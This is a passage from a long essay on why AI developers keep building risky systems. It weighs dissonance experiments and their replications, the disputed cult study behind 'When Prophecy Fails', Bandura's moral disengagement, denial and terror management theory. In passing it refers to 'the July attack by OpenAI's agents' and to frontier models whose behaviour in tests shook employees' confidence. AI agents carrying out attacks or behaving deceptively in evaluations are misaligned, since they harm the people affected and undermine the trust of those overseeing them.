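Bengio was also recalling his earlier thoughts after deciding they were mistaken, and people who do this can exaggerate how blind they used to be. He accepts that biases probably still affect his thinking, and asks people on both sides of the debate to examine the emotions behind their certainty. According to Time, the higher salaries in industry had never tempted him. He therefore had less money at stake than frontier lab staff, but he had built his career and identity on the belief that AI research did good.

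### The experiment with one dollar and twenty

Personal accounts can't show whether dissonance changes what people believe, so Festinger tested this with James Carlsmith in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (1959). Male students at Stanford University spent an hour on dull tasks, such as turning pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then offered some of them either $1 or $20 (more than $200 in today's money) to tell the next participant, who was secretly working for the experimenters, that the tasks were enjoyable.

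Later an interviewer asked all the students how enjoyable the tasks had been, on a scale from −5 to +5. Those who had told no lie averaged −0.45, those who had lied for $20 averaged −0.05, and those who had lied for $1 averaged +1.35. Festinger and Carlsmith reasoned that $20 was a good enough reason to lie, so the students who received it felt little conflict. The students who had lied for $1 had no such excuse, and they resolved the conflict by deciding that the tasks had not been so bad.

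By this reasoning, highly paid engineers at AI companies resemble the students who received $20, because they can tell themselves they do the work for the money and have less need to believe that it is good. Employees who could earn as much in a safer field don't have that excuse, so they should be the most likely to persuade themselves that their work helps.

But each group had only 20 students, after the researchers excluded 11 of the original 71. With groups of that size, a measured *d* must be about 0.64 or more to be significant, so a small effect would have reached significance only if it was overestimated.

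### What 39 laboratories found

Psychologists later varied how free people were to refuse, instead of how much they were paid. People who freely agree to argue against their own view can't blame the experimenter, so they should feel more dissonance than people who were told to do it. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) tested this prediction on 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*. They based their procedure on a 1983 experiment by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper, which had only 10 people in each group and found an implausibly large effect (*d* = 2.40).

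In most laboratories, the students read that their university was considering a substantial rise in tuition fees and that a committee wanted arguments about it. Some had to write arguments in favour of the rise, which most students opposed. Others had the same task, but the experimenter first reminded them that it was voluntary, and they signed a form saying they understood this. A comparison group received the same reminder but suggested other policies for the university to examine. Afterwards everyone rated the fee rise on a nine-point scale, and most had already rated it at least a week earlier.

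| Group | Freedom to refuse (1–9) | Support for the rise after writing (1–9) | Average change in support | Felt conflicted (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for the rise, reminded of their choice | 6.50 | 2.60 | +1.00 | 2.61 |
| Argued for the rise, simply told to write | 4.44 | 2.66 | +0.97 | 2.66 |
| Suggested other policies, reminded of their choice | 6.91 | 2.14 | +0.47 | 1.89 |

The reminder made students feel much freer to refuse (*d* = 0.77) but had almost no effect on their attitudes. After exclusions, the data from 38 laboratories gave a *d* of −0.03 for the effect of choice on support for the fee rise (95 percent confidence interval −0.10 to 0.04) and 0.02 for its effect on the change in support (−0.07 to 0.11). An earlier pooled analysis of such experiments had estimated the effect at 0.81.

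Students who argued for the fee rise did end up more favourable to it than those who received the same reminder but suggested other policies (*d* = 0.26, interval 0.18 to 0.34). Support among those who argued for the rise had also increased more since the first survey (*d* = 0.31, interval 0.22 to 0.41).

These effects are small. The comparison group also became 0.47 points more favourable, so arguing for the rise added only about half a point on a nine-point scale. On average, the writers still strongly opposed the rise. Years of defending a company's strategy may shift attitudes more, but we can't estimate how much more from this experiment.

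The result fits Festinger's original idea that inconsistency alone is enough to cause dissonance, as Sleegers said in the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*. The students who argued for the rise also felt more conflicted (*d* = 0.58) and more uncomfortable (*d* = 0.22) than the comparison group, as Festinger would have predicted.

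It is less clear that the discomfort changed their minds. Among the students who argued for the rise after the reminder, those who felt more conflicted favoured it less afterwards. One would expect the opposite if the conflict had pushed them to change, although students who had changed their minds may have relieved the discomfort before they reported it.

The students had to think of reasons for a fee rise, and some may have found their own reasons convincing. Vaidis and colleagues could not rule out this simpler explanation. Someone who spends years telling recruits and reporters why a careful company must stay in the lead could come to believe it the same way, even without a guilty conscience.

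### The dispute over the replication

The dissonance researchers Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones objected that the students who were told to write had rated their freedom to refuse at 4.44, near the middle of the scale. If these students also felt fairly free, they may have felt dissonance too, and the experiment had no proper low-choice group. Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024) then reanalysed the data in *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control* and found that students who argued for the rise changed their attitudes to match what they had written only if they reported high freedom of choice.

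The replication team answered both points in *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024). They found nine earlier studies in which the low-choice group felt even freer, but the researchers still interpreted the results as support for the theory. They also pointed out that the reanalysis had only found a correlation. Students who strongly opposed higher fees may have felt less free when writing in favour of them, and may also have been harder to persuade, whether or not they felt dissonance.

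The Harmon-Joneses' point about freedom is reasonable, but it doesn't fully defend the classic prediction. The two groups differed by two points in how free they felt, so if dissonance increased steadily with freedom, some difference in attitudes should have appeared among almost 2,800 students. The objection therefore works only if dissonance depends on a threshold of felt freedom that the low-choice students had already passed, and psychologists have never agreed on whether such a threshold exists.

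Other critics questioned the team's preparation. *Was this Registered Report pilot tested?* objects that the published account does not mention any pilot test of the study. The team did test 15 possible essay topics beforehand, but this did not check whether the whole procedure creates dissonance. The Harmon-Joneses also criticised the choice of experiment, in a column that QOSHE republished as *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026). They noted that Croyle and Cooper had reported two experiments in 1983 and had found the predicted attitude change in only one. This is a fair criticism of the replication, but it also shows that the original evidence was shaky.

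Sleegers and colleagues think much of the older evidence is just as weak. They examined 104 experiments that used essay writing in this way. Excluding their own, the experiments had a median of 13.5 people per group, and none were preregistered. Detecting an effect of typical size in social psychology (*d* = 0.43) requires 86 people per group, but the largest groups in any earlier experiment had 70.

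They also answered a suggestion that a short unrelated task at the start had weakened the effect. They replied that people have almost always just been doing something else, so if a brief task can remove dissonance, researchers would rarely see it in everyday life. The same reply applies to attempts to explain someone's whole career by dissonance, because a theory that works only under delicate laboratory conditions is a poor explanation for behaviour that lasts for years.

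### "When Prophecy Fails"

*When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, describes a famous real-life example. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, believed that she received messages from extraterrestrials, and a small group formed around her. She predicted that a great flood would strike on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers before it came. The three psychologists and several paid observers joined the group by pretending to believe.

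Neither the saucers nor the flood came. Early that morning Martin announced a new message that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. According to the book, her committed followers then believed more firmly and began to seek publicity and converts, which they had avoided until then. Many people know the theory from this story, which suggests that the more someone has staked on a belief, the harder they will cling to it when it fails.

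In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Kelly (2025) argues from newly opened archives that the story is largely false. The group had been seeking converts for months. Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of Martin's most important followers, had published her prophecy in a magazine and announced a book of her teachings. On 18 December, three days before the flood was due, Riecken himself wrote in his notes that newspaper publicity had led to "a great deal of proselytizing".

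The researchers also influenced the group they were observing. Martin's followers treated Riecken as a spiritual authority and called him Brother Henry. After the saucers failed to arrive, Riecken mocked Martin's first explanation, went outside and asked Laughead to help him with his doubts. Laughead replied that he had given up almost everything and "can't afford to doubt". Riecken then went back in and declared that his doubts had gone, and Martin brightened and wrote the message about God's mercy.

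The belief did not last either. The group broke up, and Martin told a UFO magazine that she had not really expected a spaceman to pick her up physically. Kelly found no defence of the prophecy in 24 later volumes of her teachings. He also cites studies of other religious groups, most of which lost conviction or recruited less after their predictions failed.

Some scholars think Kelly goes too far. Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO beliefs, told The Debrief in *Alarm Bells Went Off* that Kelly should have paid more attention to how Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs after the prophecy failed. Kelly counts only continued belief in the specific prophecy. But Laughead later said that perhaps "it was our spirits that were lifted", and people who can't accept that they were wrong often reinterpret a prediction in this way.

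The Harmon-Joneses reply that Festinger never said people would always believe more strongly after a failed prediction, or that the effect would last forever. He and his co-authors had set five conditions for belief to strengthen. The Harmon-Joneses cite a 1975 experiment in which Christians read an article denying that Jesus was the son of God. Those who thought the article was true later expressed a stronger belief in Jesus's divinity. They also point to thousands of other studies, but that number is less reassuring if most were as small as the essay experiments.

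A commenter on the forum LessWrong, under *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, argued that if Kelly is right, Festinger's team did what its own theory says people do. It saw its prediction fail and then promoted the theory more energetically than ever. But Kelly concludes that the psychologists knew their account was false. If so, they were deceiving other people, and dissonance theory is about how people convince themselves.

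Kelly is most persuasive about the recruiting, because the evidence comes from the researchers' own notes. He is less persuasive about what Martin privately believed, since her silence about the prophecy in later years could have come from embarrassment. Either way, the book no longer shows that committed people believe more strongly after a belief fails. Kelly's evidence also makes it less surprising that Bengio publicly changed his mind after decades of AI research.

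*Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys* extends the criticism beyond cults, citing research on military conscription and fraternities in which people who had gone through coerced or demanding experiences did not come to value them more. Fraternities are a better test of the classic theory than conscription, because conscripts had no choice and could blame the state. According to the Association for Psychological Science, Aronson had found that people who went through an embarrassing initiation to join a discussion group liked it more, although the group was deliberately boring. But members of fraternities with harsh initiations did not show more solidarity than others. Getting a job at a frontier lab is also hard, but this evidence gives little reason to assume that the effort makes people loyal.

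### Eight ways to avoid self-blame

Bandura asked how people with ordinary moral standards can do harm without feeling much discomfort. In *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (1999), he argued that people normally avoid doing harm because they would condemn themselves for it, but can switch off this self-blame for a particular act while keeping their standards. His account fits AI developers better than Festinger's experiments do, because a developer can go on believing in the danger and only has to stop feeling responsible for it.

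Bandura described eight mechanisms:

| Mechanism | What the person does | Closest example from AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | Presents the harmful act as serving a worthy purpose | Anthropic staff race to be first, Coxon says, because they think no rival would be as responsible |
| Euphemistic labelling | Describes the act in mild or technical words | Executives choose sober words for the press and admit their fear in private, according to Coxon |
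| Advantageous comparison | Compares the act with something worse | Companies keep going partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors, according to Marks |
| Displacement of responsibility | Says that authorities or circumstances dictated the act | Marks also says that commercial pressure keeps the companies going |
| Diffusion of responsibility | Spreads responsibility over so many people that nobody feels much of it | Hinton consoled himself that somebody else would have done his work |
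| Disregard or distortion of consequences | Ignores, doubts or plays down the harm | Bengio recalls "looking the other way" |
| Dehumanisation | Thinks of the victims as less than human | No clear example; Bengio thinks of his young grandson, which has the opposite effect |
| Attribution of blame | Blames the victims, or claims that an opponent forced the act | Coxon says "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helped to justify pushing ahead |

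Some of these examples fit Bandura's theory badly. He was mainly trying to explain how people such as soldiers and terrorists can be cruel to others. Extinction would also kill the developers and their children, so the developers would gain little by thinking of the victims as less than human. In the example about blame, the developers blame their competitors, who would be only a few of the victims.

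The better matches raise a different problem because they may be true. In a statement warning the public about the danger, Marks described why companies continue. Competitors may be less responsible, and commercial pressure certainly exists. Bandura's list is so broad that almost any reason for continuing fits one of its headings. A match therefore doesn't show that someone has morally disengaged.

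Diffusion of responsibility is the most plausible of the eight mechanisms for an ordinary employee. Large teams build each model, and an engineer who improves one part of the training process can easily feel that the company is responsible for the result. Disregard of consequences fits people like Hubinger and Marks least, since they have said publicly that the technology could kill everyone.

Most of the evidence for Bandura's theory is correlational. Researchers typically ask people how far they agree with excuses for harmful behaviour, then compare the answers with how they behave. *Moral Disengagement Among Children and Youth* (Gini, Pozzoli and Hymel, 2014) pooled 27 samples with 17,776 young people aged 8 to 18 and found a correlation of 0.28 between moral disengagement and aggression, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Differences in disengagement therefore account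 for only about 8 percent of the variation in aggression. The correlation also doesn't show which comes first, because a child may hit someone and look for an excuse afterwards.

Prison staff are a closer parallel to AI companies, because some of them carry out a harmful task while others in the same workplace do protective work. *The Role of Moral Disengagement in the Execution Process* (Osofsky, Bandura and Zimbardo, 2005) surveyed 246 staff at three American prisons. Members of the execution teams showed the most moral disengagement, while staff who supported the prisoners and the families showed the least. If AI companies follow the same pattern, engineers who make models more capable should disengage more than safety researchers. But the survey can't show whether the job changed people or attracted those who already found it easier to avoid blaming themselves.

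In 1975 Bandura, Bill Underwood and Michael Fromson asked students to punish other people's mistakes with what the students believed were electric shocks. The students chose stronger shocks when they shared responsibility with others and when they had overheard someone describe the victims in degrading terms. This supports a causal role for two of the eight mechanisms, at least for brief acts in a laboratory.

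### How much of the explanation still stands

The 2024 replication found that acting against one's beliefs is uncomfortable and that arguing for a position makes people slightly more sympathetic to it, so it still makes sense to believe both. It is no longer reasonable to rely on the claim that free choice reliably makes people change their attitudes more, or on the story of believers who redoubled their efforts when the flood did not come. Sharing responsibility probably makes it easier to do harm, but researchers have not shown that Bandura's eight mechanisms keep people in harmful careers.

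The best evidence that AI researchers justify themselves is what they say about their own thinking. Bengio describes looking away from an argument he understood, and Hinton calls his own consolation an excuse. Rotblat described something similar when he explained how he came to work on the atomic bomb. These accounts are valuable because each man admitted something unflattering. But all three had changed course by the time they spoke, so they may not be typical of people who stay.

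Dissonance theory also explains everyone's behaviour too easily. An employee who stops worrying has changed a belief, one who worries and stays has found a justification, and one who resigns has changed their conduct. Sleegers and colleagues warn that a theory that allows so many ways to reduce dissonance may be impossible to refute. To explain the behaviour of AI developers, its supporters would have to predict which people will respond in which way.

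Even clear evidence of self-justification would not show that a developer's reasons are wrong. The world may be safer with careful people building AI, and those people may find that thought comforting. Comforting reasons need closer checking, because the people who hold them have less incentive to look for faults. According to the Association for Psychological Science's article on Aronson's work, each step people justify makes it harder to admit that the first one was a mistake.

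## Denial and avoidance: looking away from an unbearable thought

People who justify building AI have to think about the danger long enough to find a reason to continue. Others may avoid thinking about it altogether. Joep Meindertsma, who founded the campaign group PauseAI, and Igor Ivanov, a psychotherapist whose clients include people working on AI safety, believe that many people dismiss AI risk or put it aside because it frightens them.

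PauseAI's *The difficult psychology of existential risk* argues that most people first respond to the idea of existential risk from AI with ridicule and disbelief, and often feel fear only after thinking about it for a long time. To accept the danger, they would have to give up comforting beliefs, such as that competent people are in charge or that their children will grow old. It is less painful to decide that the people warning them want attention or belong to a cult. PauseAI thinks acceptance is even harder for AI researchers, who would also have to admit that their own work is dangerous. It quotes Bengio as saying that he hadn't wanted to think about it too much.

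Both men also draw on their own experience. Meindertsma thought about AI safety for about seven years without feeling scared. After OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, he made himself picture how things could go wrong in his own life, and for about two months he cried every few days. Ivanov had panic attacks in 2022 after he read a conversation in which LaMDA, a Google chatbot, claimed to have feelings. He asked the technical experts he knew whether he should worry. Most told him it was no big deal, but he found their arguments weak.

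People who have gone through this can easily assume that everyone who disagrees with them is suppressing the same fear. Ivanov and Meindertsma are aware of this problem and accept that people who fear AI also have delusions and unhealthy ways of coping.

### Rejecting the danger, not feeling it and not acting on it

People use "denial" for several responses to the claim that AI could end humanity. Some people, such as Jensen Huang, reject the claim. Others accept it but feel very little about it, and others accept it and carry on as before.

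The sociologist Stanley Cohen drew a similar distinction in *States of Denial* (2001), a book about how people respond to atrocities. In literal denial, a person says the thing isn't happening. In interpretive denial, they accept the facts but give them a harmless meaning, as a government does when it calls the expulsion of a minority a "population exchange". In implicatory denial, they accept the facts and their meaning but not the emotional, moral or practical consequences.

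| Response to AI risk | Example | Cohen's closest term | A possible reason that doesn't involve fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting the claim | Huang calls it "complete nonsense" | Literal denial | The person has studied the argument and found it weak |
| Accepting the facts but not their meaning | Someone treats the July attack by OpenAI's agents as an ordinary software fault | Interpretive denial | The person thinks better engineering will fix it |
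| Accepting the claim without feeling it | A researcher gives extinction a 5 percent chance and never worries about it | Implicatory denial | The idea is too abstract to cause any emotion |
| Accepting the claim without acting on it | An employee expects a possible catastrophe and keeps training more capable models | Implicatory denial | The employee thinks the world is safer if they stay |

Cohen's implicatory denial covers both a lack of feeling and a lack of action, but for AI developers we need to separate the two. Hubinger and Marks, for example, have warned the public in alarming terms and still work at Anthropic. If they are in denial, it can't be because they failed to notice the danger.

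Cohen also wrote mostly about atrocities that had already happened. An AI catastrophe is only predicted, and a person who rejects a prediction is in denial only if there are good reasons to believe it. Calling someone a denier therefore assumes that those reasons exist, which is the point in dispute.

Hieu Pham, an engineer at OpenAI, seems to have accepted the danger before he felt it. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* reports that he wrote on X in February 2026, "I finally feel the existential threat that AI is posing". The word "finally" suggests that he already knew the argument. He had probably heard it many times, since Growthyweb's *What Will Be Left For Humans To Do?* (2026) notes that he had worked at Google Brain and xAI. But he also asked what would be left for humans to do, so he may have feared that people would lose their work and purpose rather than their lives.

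Nothing in Pham's words suggests that he had been avoiding the feeling. Axios describes a week when several AI insiders raised the alarm as new models improved quickly and began to build products themselves. Pham may have found the threat easier to feel once he could see it in his daily work.

Ivanov also experienced this gap between belief and feeling when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. He had been living in Russia and had accepted a few days earlier that war was possible, but he was still deeply shocked when it began.

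Meindertsma suspects that AI safety attracts people who are good at keeping ideas separate from feelings. Someone who can discuss extinction calmly is more likely to follow the argument to its conclusion and less likely to feel anything about it. This could explain much of the calm at frontier labs, and it would mean that some of these people have no fear to suppress, but nobody seems to have tested it.

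### Choosing not to know

Psychologists and economists call it information avoidance when people turn down useful information that would take little or no money or effort to get. In the simplest economic models, people have no reason to do this, because they can always ignore what they learn. People who avoid information must therefore expect the knowledge itself to hurt, or to make it harder to do what they want.

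Ananda Ganguly and Joshua Tasoff tested this with real medical results in *Fantasy and Dread* (2017). They offered students a blood test for two types of herpes virus and let them give up $10 to avoid being tested. About 5 percent did so for the type that usually causes cold sores, and about 16 percent for the type that usually causes genital herpes, which most people would find more upsetting. So people avoid information more when it is more threatening, but even then a large majority of these students chose to know.

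Huntington's disease is a closer comparison to extinction. It is a fatal inherited brain disease, and each child of an affected parent has a 50 percent chance of developing it. A genetic test gives a definite answer, but Emily Oster, Ira Shoulson and Ray Dorsey found in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (2013) that few people at risk take it before they have symptoms. Those who had not taken it made major decisions, such as when to retire, much as if they were healthy, while people who knew they had the disease planned quite differently.

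Saving for retirement is sensible for an AI researcher who sees a 10 percent chance of catastrophe within a decade, because there is still a 90 percent chance of needing the money. The researcher would look more like the untested people if the 10 percent never affected any decision.

People also avoid information for selfish reasons. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang let participants choose between $6 and $5 for themselves. When participants could see that taking $6 would leave a stranger with $1 instead of $5, about three-quarters took $5. Other participants had to click a button to find out what the stranger would get, and 44 percent didn't click, even though it cost nothing. They had nothing to fear from the answer, but not knowing it let them take the extra dollar without feeling mean.

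A company could do the same by not testing a model for abilities that would force it to delay a release. Frontier labs do run such tests, however, and by November 2026 many employees had seen how their strongest models behaved in the tests and lost confidence in them. These employees were not avoiding the information, so if avoidance explains why they stay, they must be avoiding its emotional meaning, which is much harder to observe.

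### Psychic numbing and normalcy bias

The American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton gave the best-known account of how people push away feelings about mass death. In 1962 he interviewed survivors of the atomic bombing of Hiroshima, and published his findings in *Death in Life* (1967). Survivors told him they were surrounded by dead and dying people and quickly stopped feeling anything. Lifton called this psychic numbing. It protected people from emotions that would have overwhelmed them, but in some survivors it lasted long after the danger had passed.

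Lifton later argued that people who lived with the threat of nuclear war, including those who designed the weapons and planned their use, had numbed themselves too. The evidence for this is weaker, because the survivors had lived through something terrible and could describe the moment when their feelings stopped. Weapons designers had only imagined the deaths, and may never have had strong feelings about them to shut out. AI developers are much more like the designers than the survivors.

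The psychologist Paul Slovic uses the same term differently, to mean that people's feelings don't grow in proportion to the number of victims. PauseAI similarly notes that people don't care ten times as much about a thousand deaths as about a hundred.

In one of Slovic's best-known experiments, published in 2007, he, Deborah Small and George Loewenstein found that people gave about twice as much money after reading about one hungry girl called Rokia as after reading statistics about millions of hungry people. Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman found no such difference in a larger replication. Their result makes it less certain that large numbers make people care less, though most people would still struggle to feel 80 million times as bad about 80 million deaths as about one.

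In Lifton's account a person blocks a feeling, while in Slovic's the feeling never becomes strong. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent and isn't worried could fit either account, but only Lifton's would imply that the researcher is afraid.

Normalcy bias, the tendency to underestimate the chance of disaster and expect life to go on as usual, doesn't require fear either. PauseAI reports that about 80 percent of people show signs of it in disasters, and that survivors of the 11 September 2001 attacks waited six minutes on average before starting to leave the towers. About a thousand of them first shut down their computers or finished other office tasks.

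The 80 percent figure is hard to interpret, because the examples range from people who don't shelter from a tornado to people who kept shaking hands early in the Covid pandemic. A sensible person might also need about six minutes to find out what had happened and ask colleagues what to do. Expecting things to stay normal usually works well, since most fire alarms are false.

AI developers may have a slower form of the same bias. Each new model is somewhat more capable than the last, and so far each release has left daily life much as it was. An employee who has seen this happen ten times will tend to expect it again, even if the next model might frighten someone who had been away for five years.

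PauseAI also points out that humans have inborn fears of heights, sudden loud noises and big animals with sharp teeth, and that a superintelligent AI triggers none of them. This explanation, that people don't act because the idea doesn't frighten them enough, doesn't fit easily with PauseAI's other claim that they look away because it is so frightening. Each may be true of different people, but we would need some way to tell which explanation applies to a given person.

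### Terror management theory

Psychologists have tried to detect hidden fear of death since the 1980s. The best-known attempt, terror management theory, draws on the anthropologist Ernest Becker. *Evidence For Terror Management Theory* (Rosenblatt, Greenberg and colleagues, 1989) explains that humans are intelligent enough to know they will die, which could fill them with terror. According to the theory, culture protects them by offering a worldview in which life has meaning. People who live up to its standards gain self-esteem and a kind of immortality, through religion or by contributing to something that will outlast them.

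If this is right, people who have just thought about their own death should defend their worldview more strongly. They should be harsher towards anyone who violates its values and more generous towards anyone who upholds them. Researchers call this the mortality salience hypothesis.

Rosenblatt and colleagues first tested terror management theory on 22 municipal court judges in an American city. About half of the judges answered two written questions, one about what would happen to them as they physically died and one about the emotions the thought of their death aroused. All the judges then set bail for a woman accused of prostitution. Those who had written about death set it at $455 on average, and the others at $50.

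The judges who had written about death did not report more anxiety or a worse mood than the other judges. The theory allows for this, because the defences are supposed to work before people feel any terror. But it also means that the researchers never observed the fear and had to infer it from the bail the judges set.

In a second experiment with students, only those who disapproved of prostitution became harsher. They set bail at $414 on average after writing about death and $78 otherwise. Students with more favourable views set it at $146 after writing about death and $118 otherwise. This fits the theory well, since only students who disapproved of prostitution would have seen the woman as a threat to their values.

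Both samples were very small, though. If the 22 judges were split evenly between the two groups, the reported statistics imply an effect size (*d*) of about 0.92, just above the roughly 0.89 needed for significance with groups of that size.

A later paper by the theory's supporters, *A dual-process model of defense against conscious and unconscious death-related thoughts* (1999), proposes that people respond to conscious thoughts of death by suppressing them or by thinking of death as far in the future. When these thoughts are unconscious but still active, people instead defend their worldview and self-esteem, even if these have no logical connection with death.

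Under this theory, an engineer at a frontier lab who reads about extinction might first decide that superintelligence is decades away. Later, without noticing the connection, the engineer might become more devoted to technological progress and the company's mission. But a safety researcher with a different worldview should become more convinced that AI is dangerous. The theory can therefore fit either reaction unless someone records each person's values in advance.

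People can comfort themselves about their own death by thinking that their children, their country or their discoveries will survive them, but none of these would last if AI killed everyone. Reminders of extinction might therefore have a much stronger effect than reminders of individual death, or a different one. Most terror management experiments provide little evidence on this, because participants are asked only about their own deaths.

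### The Many Labs 4 replication

Many Labs 4 was a large attempt to repeat a terror management experiment from 1994. American participants wrote about their own death or about watching television. They then read one essay that praised the United States and one that criticised it, and rated the writers. In the original experiment, those who had written about death preferred the pro-American writer more strongly than those who had written about television.

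In *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, 2019), 21 American laboratories repeated the experiment with more than 2,200 people. To test whether expert advice helps a replication succeed, the organisers randomly assigned about half of the laboratories to design their own version without consulting experts. The others followed a procedure that the organisers had developed with several of the original authors. Neither group reproduced the effect, so the organisers couldn't tell whether advice helps.

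The main analysis in the final paper covered 1,550 people at 17 laboratories. Lakens (2022) reports an effect of Hedges' *g* = 0.07, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17. Hedges' *g* is almost the same as *d*.

Armand Chatard, Gilad Hirschberger and Tom Pyszczynski, one of the theory's founders, disputed this result. They argued that the organisers' plan required at least 40 people in each condition at every laboratory, and that several laboratories had fewer. When they analysed only the laboratories that had enough people and had followed the experts' procedure, they found a significant effect.

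In *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues then analysed the data under every combination of exclusion rules that either side had proposed, producing 45 datasets. Some rules kept only white participants born in the United States, or only those who identified strongly with the country, because the original researchers expected the effect mainly in those people. The table shows estimates from some of these datasets.

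| Data included | People | Laboratories | Estimated effect | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All usable data | 2,211 | 21 | 0.01 | −0.11 to 0.12 |
| White and US-born only | 983 | 16 | −0.04 | −0.20 to 0.12 |
| Chatard's choice of laboratories, all participants | 699 | 7 | 0.08 | −0.12 to 0.28 |
| Chatard's choice, white and US-born only | 378 | 7 | 0.14 | −0.11 to 0.39 |
| Chatard's choice, strong American identity only | 225 | 7 | 0.18 | −0.12 to 0.49 |

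The estimates in the last three rows rise as the rules become stricter, as the theory's supporters would expect. But so does the uncertainty, and the strictest rule discards about 90 percent of the data. Hoogeveen and colleagues concluded that these smaller datasets can't settle whether the effect exists. Of the 45 datasets, 43 gave evidence against the effect, and the other two favoured it by factors of only 1.5 and 1.7. With all usable data, the results were about ten times more likely if death reminders had no effect than if they had the same positive effect everywhere.

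There was also a dispute about timing. The laboratories collected their data between September 2016 and May 2017, before and after Donald Trump's first election as president, and one of the original authors said beforehand that they would not run the study then. Ideas about America may well have been unusual in those months, and Klein and colleagues accept that the effect might appear only in certain political climates. But if a tense election can hide the effect, the theory is of limited use for explaining how people react to AI, which many also encounter in tense and unusual times.

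### Whether the wider research holds up

A single failed replication doesn't refute hundreds of other experiments. Chen, Benjamin and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the terror of publication bias*, examined between 643 and 825 studies of the mortality salience hypothesis. They concluded that some of the studies had found real effects, but that most of the studies were too small and many findings may be spurious. They advised future researchers to expect a correlation of only about 0.18 (*d* of about 0.37).

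Past studies had about 28 people in each group. With a true *d* of 0.37, a study of that size would find a significant effect only about 27 percent of the time, and only when the measured *d* was at least 0.54.

*R.I.P Terror Management* (2025), a post on Replication Index, a blog about the credibility of psychological research, is much harsher about the same data. It estimates that 43 percent of the significant findings could be false positives, but the uncertainty runs from 20 to 100 percent, so the evidence can't rule out that all of them are. Fifteen studies had results too strong for chance to explain, although error or fraud could also have produced them.

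Chen and colleagues disagree with the blog about whether any real effect remains, but both sources give reason not to rely on a typical terror management study. The theory therefore can't be treated as an established fact about AI developers.

A more recent replication tested an earlier step in the theory. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (*Registered Replication Report*, 2025) asked students at 22 laboratories in 11 countries to write about their own death or about dental pain. Some of the 3,447 participants then completed word fragments such as "COFF _ _", which can become "coffee" or "coffin". Out of a possible six death-related words, those who had written about death produced an average of only 0.17 more than those who had written about dental pain.

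Many terror management researchers believe that people first suppress thoughts of death, so these thoughts become easier to detect only after a delay. But Rife and colleagues found that students who had just been thinking about death produced more death-related words immediately than after reading an article about a hotel. People respond this way to almost any idea they have just been thinking about, so the result doesn't suggest that the students were suppressing thoughts of death.

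The laboratories collected these data over about a year from the spring of 2020, when the pandemic already had many people thinking about death. People might also suppress thoughts of a threat they live with for years, even if they don't suppress thoughts raised by a short writing task. But anyone who claims that AI developers do this now needs evidence from outside these experiments.

### From dismissal to fear

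People generally report little fear of death. According to PsyPost's *Why thinking about death makes us more religious, conservative and prejudiced*, some researchers suspect that people are reluctant to admit the fear, even to themselves. Terror management experiments were meant to test this suspicion, but they are weak, so it has much less support. When someone like Huang dismisses AI risk and a critic concludes that he must be frightened, the critic is also inferring a hidden fear from little evidence.

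Dismissal is evidence of fear only if frightened people dismiss the risk more often than other people do:

odds of fear after dismissal = odds of fear before × (share of frightened people who dismiss / share of unafraid people who dismiss)

Suppose the idea of extinction by AI frightens 30 people out of 100. Half of them dismiss it, and the other half start to worry and read more. Of the 70 who aren't frightened, 80 percent dismiss it because it sounds like science fiction. Then 15 frightened people and 56 unafraid people dismiss the risk, so 21 percent of those who dismiss it are afraid, compared with 30 percent of the whole group. In this invented case, someone who dismisses the risk is less likely to be frightened than someone picked at random.

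Fear made Ivanov and Meindertsma take AI risk more seriously. People who aren't afraid also have many reasons to dismiss it. PauseAI lists several, including the failure of every past prediction that the world would end, the long record of technology making life better and the difficulty of the technical arguments. Ivanov invented five characters who dismiss or play down the risk, and only one does so mainly to escape his fear. The others are protecting a career, going along with respected colleagues, unable to picture the danger or irritated by alarmists.

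PauseAI also cites Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who tried to stop the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 because he expected its seals to fail. According to PauseAI, none of his managers wanted to believe him. But managers who want a launch to go ahead have a motive to reject bad news even if they never feel afraid. Executives at AI companies have the same kind of motive, and outsiders can see it.

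To show that fear causes people to dismiss the risk, researchers would need to measure fear separately from dismissal. They could measure it before asking about the risk, then check whether the most frightened people dismiss the risk more often. Questionnaires may miss fears that people hide from themselves. Sweating and heart rate are harder to control than questionnaire answers, but they also rise when people are excited or annoyed.

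An experiment would be more convincing. Researchers could give everyone the same argument about AI and ask a random half to imagine what a catastrophe would do to their own families. If people dismiss AI risk because it scares them, that half should reject the argument more often than the others. Meindertsma's experience suggests they might reject it less often, because he took the danger more seriously once he had pictured it in his own life.

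Researchers could also adapt the herpes experiment to measure how much money people give up to avoid an hour-long talk about extinction by AI. Some people might pay to skip it merely because they find the subject silly, so the researchers would have to compare the amount with what people pay to avoid a talk about something harmless that they find equally silly.

Until somebody does this work, the best evidence is what people admit. Meindertsma says people often tell him that he is probably right but that they would rather not go into it because it sounds so bad. Ivanov's mother told him that she wanted to believe he was wrong. These people seem to be looking away from something that frightens them, but they came close to accepting the argument, and they don't build AI.

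## Fear without the power to act

Meindertsma found something to do about AI risk by founding PauseAI, which may be one difference between him and the people who would rather not discuss it with him.

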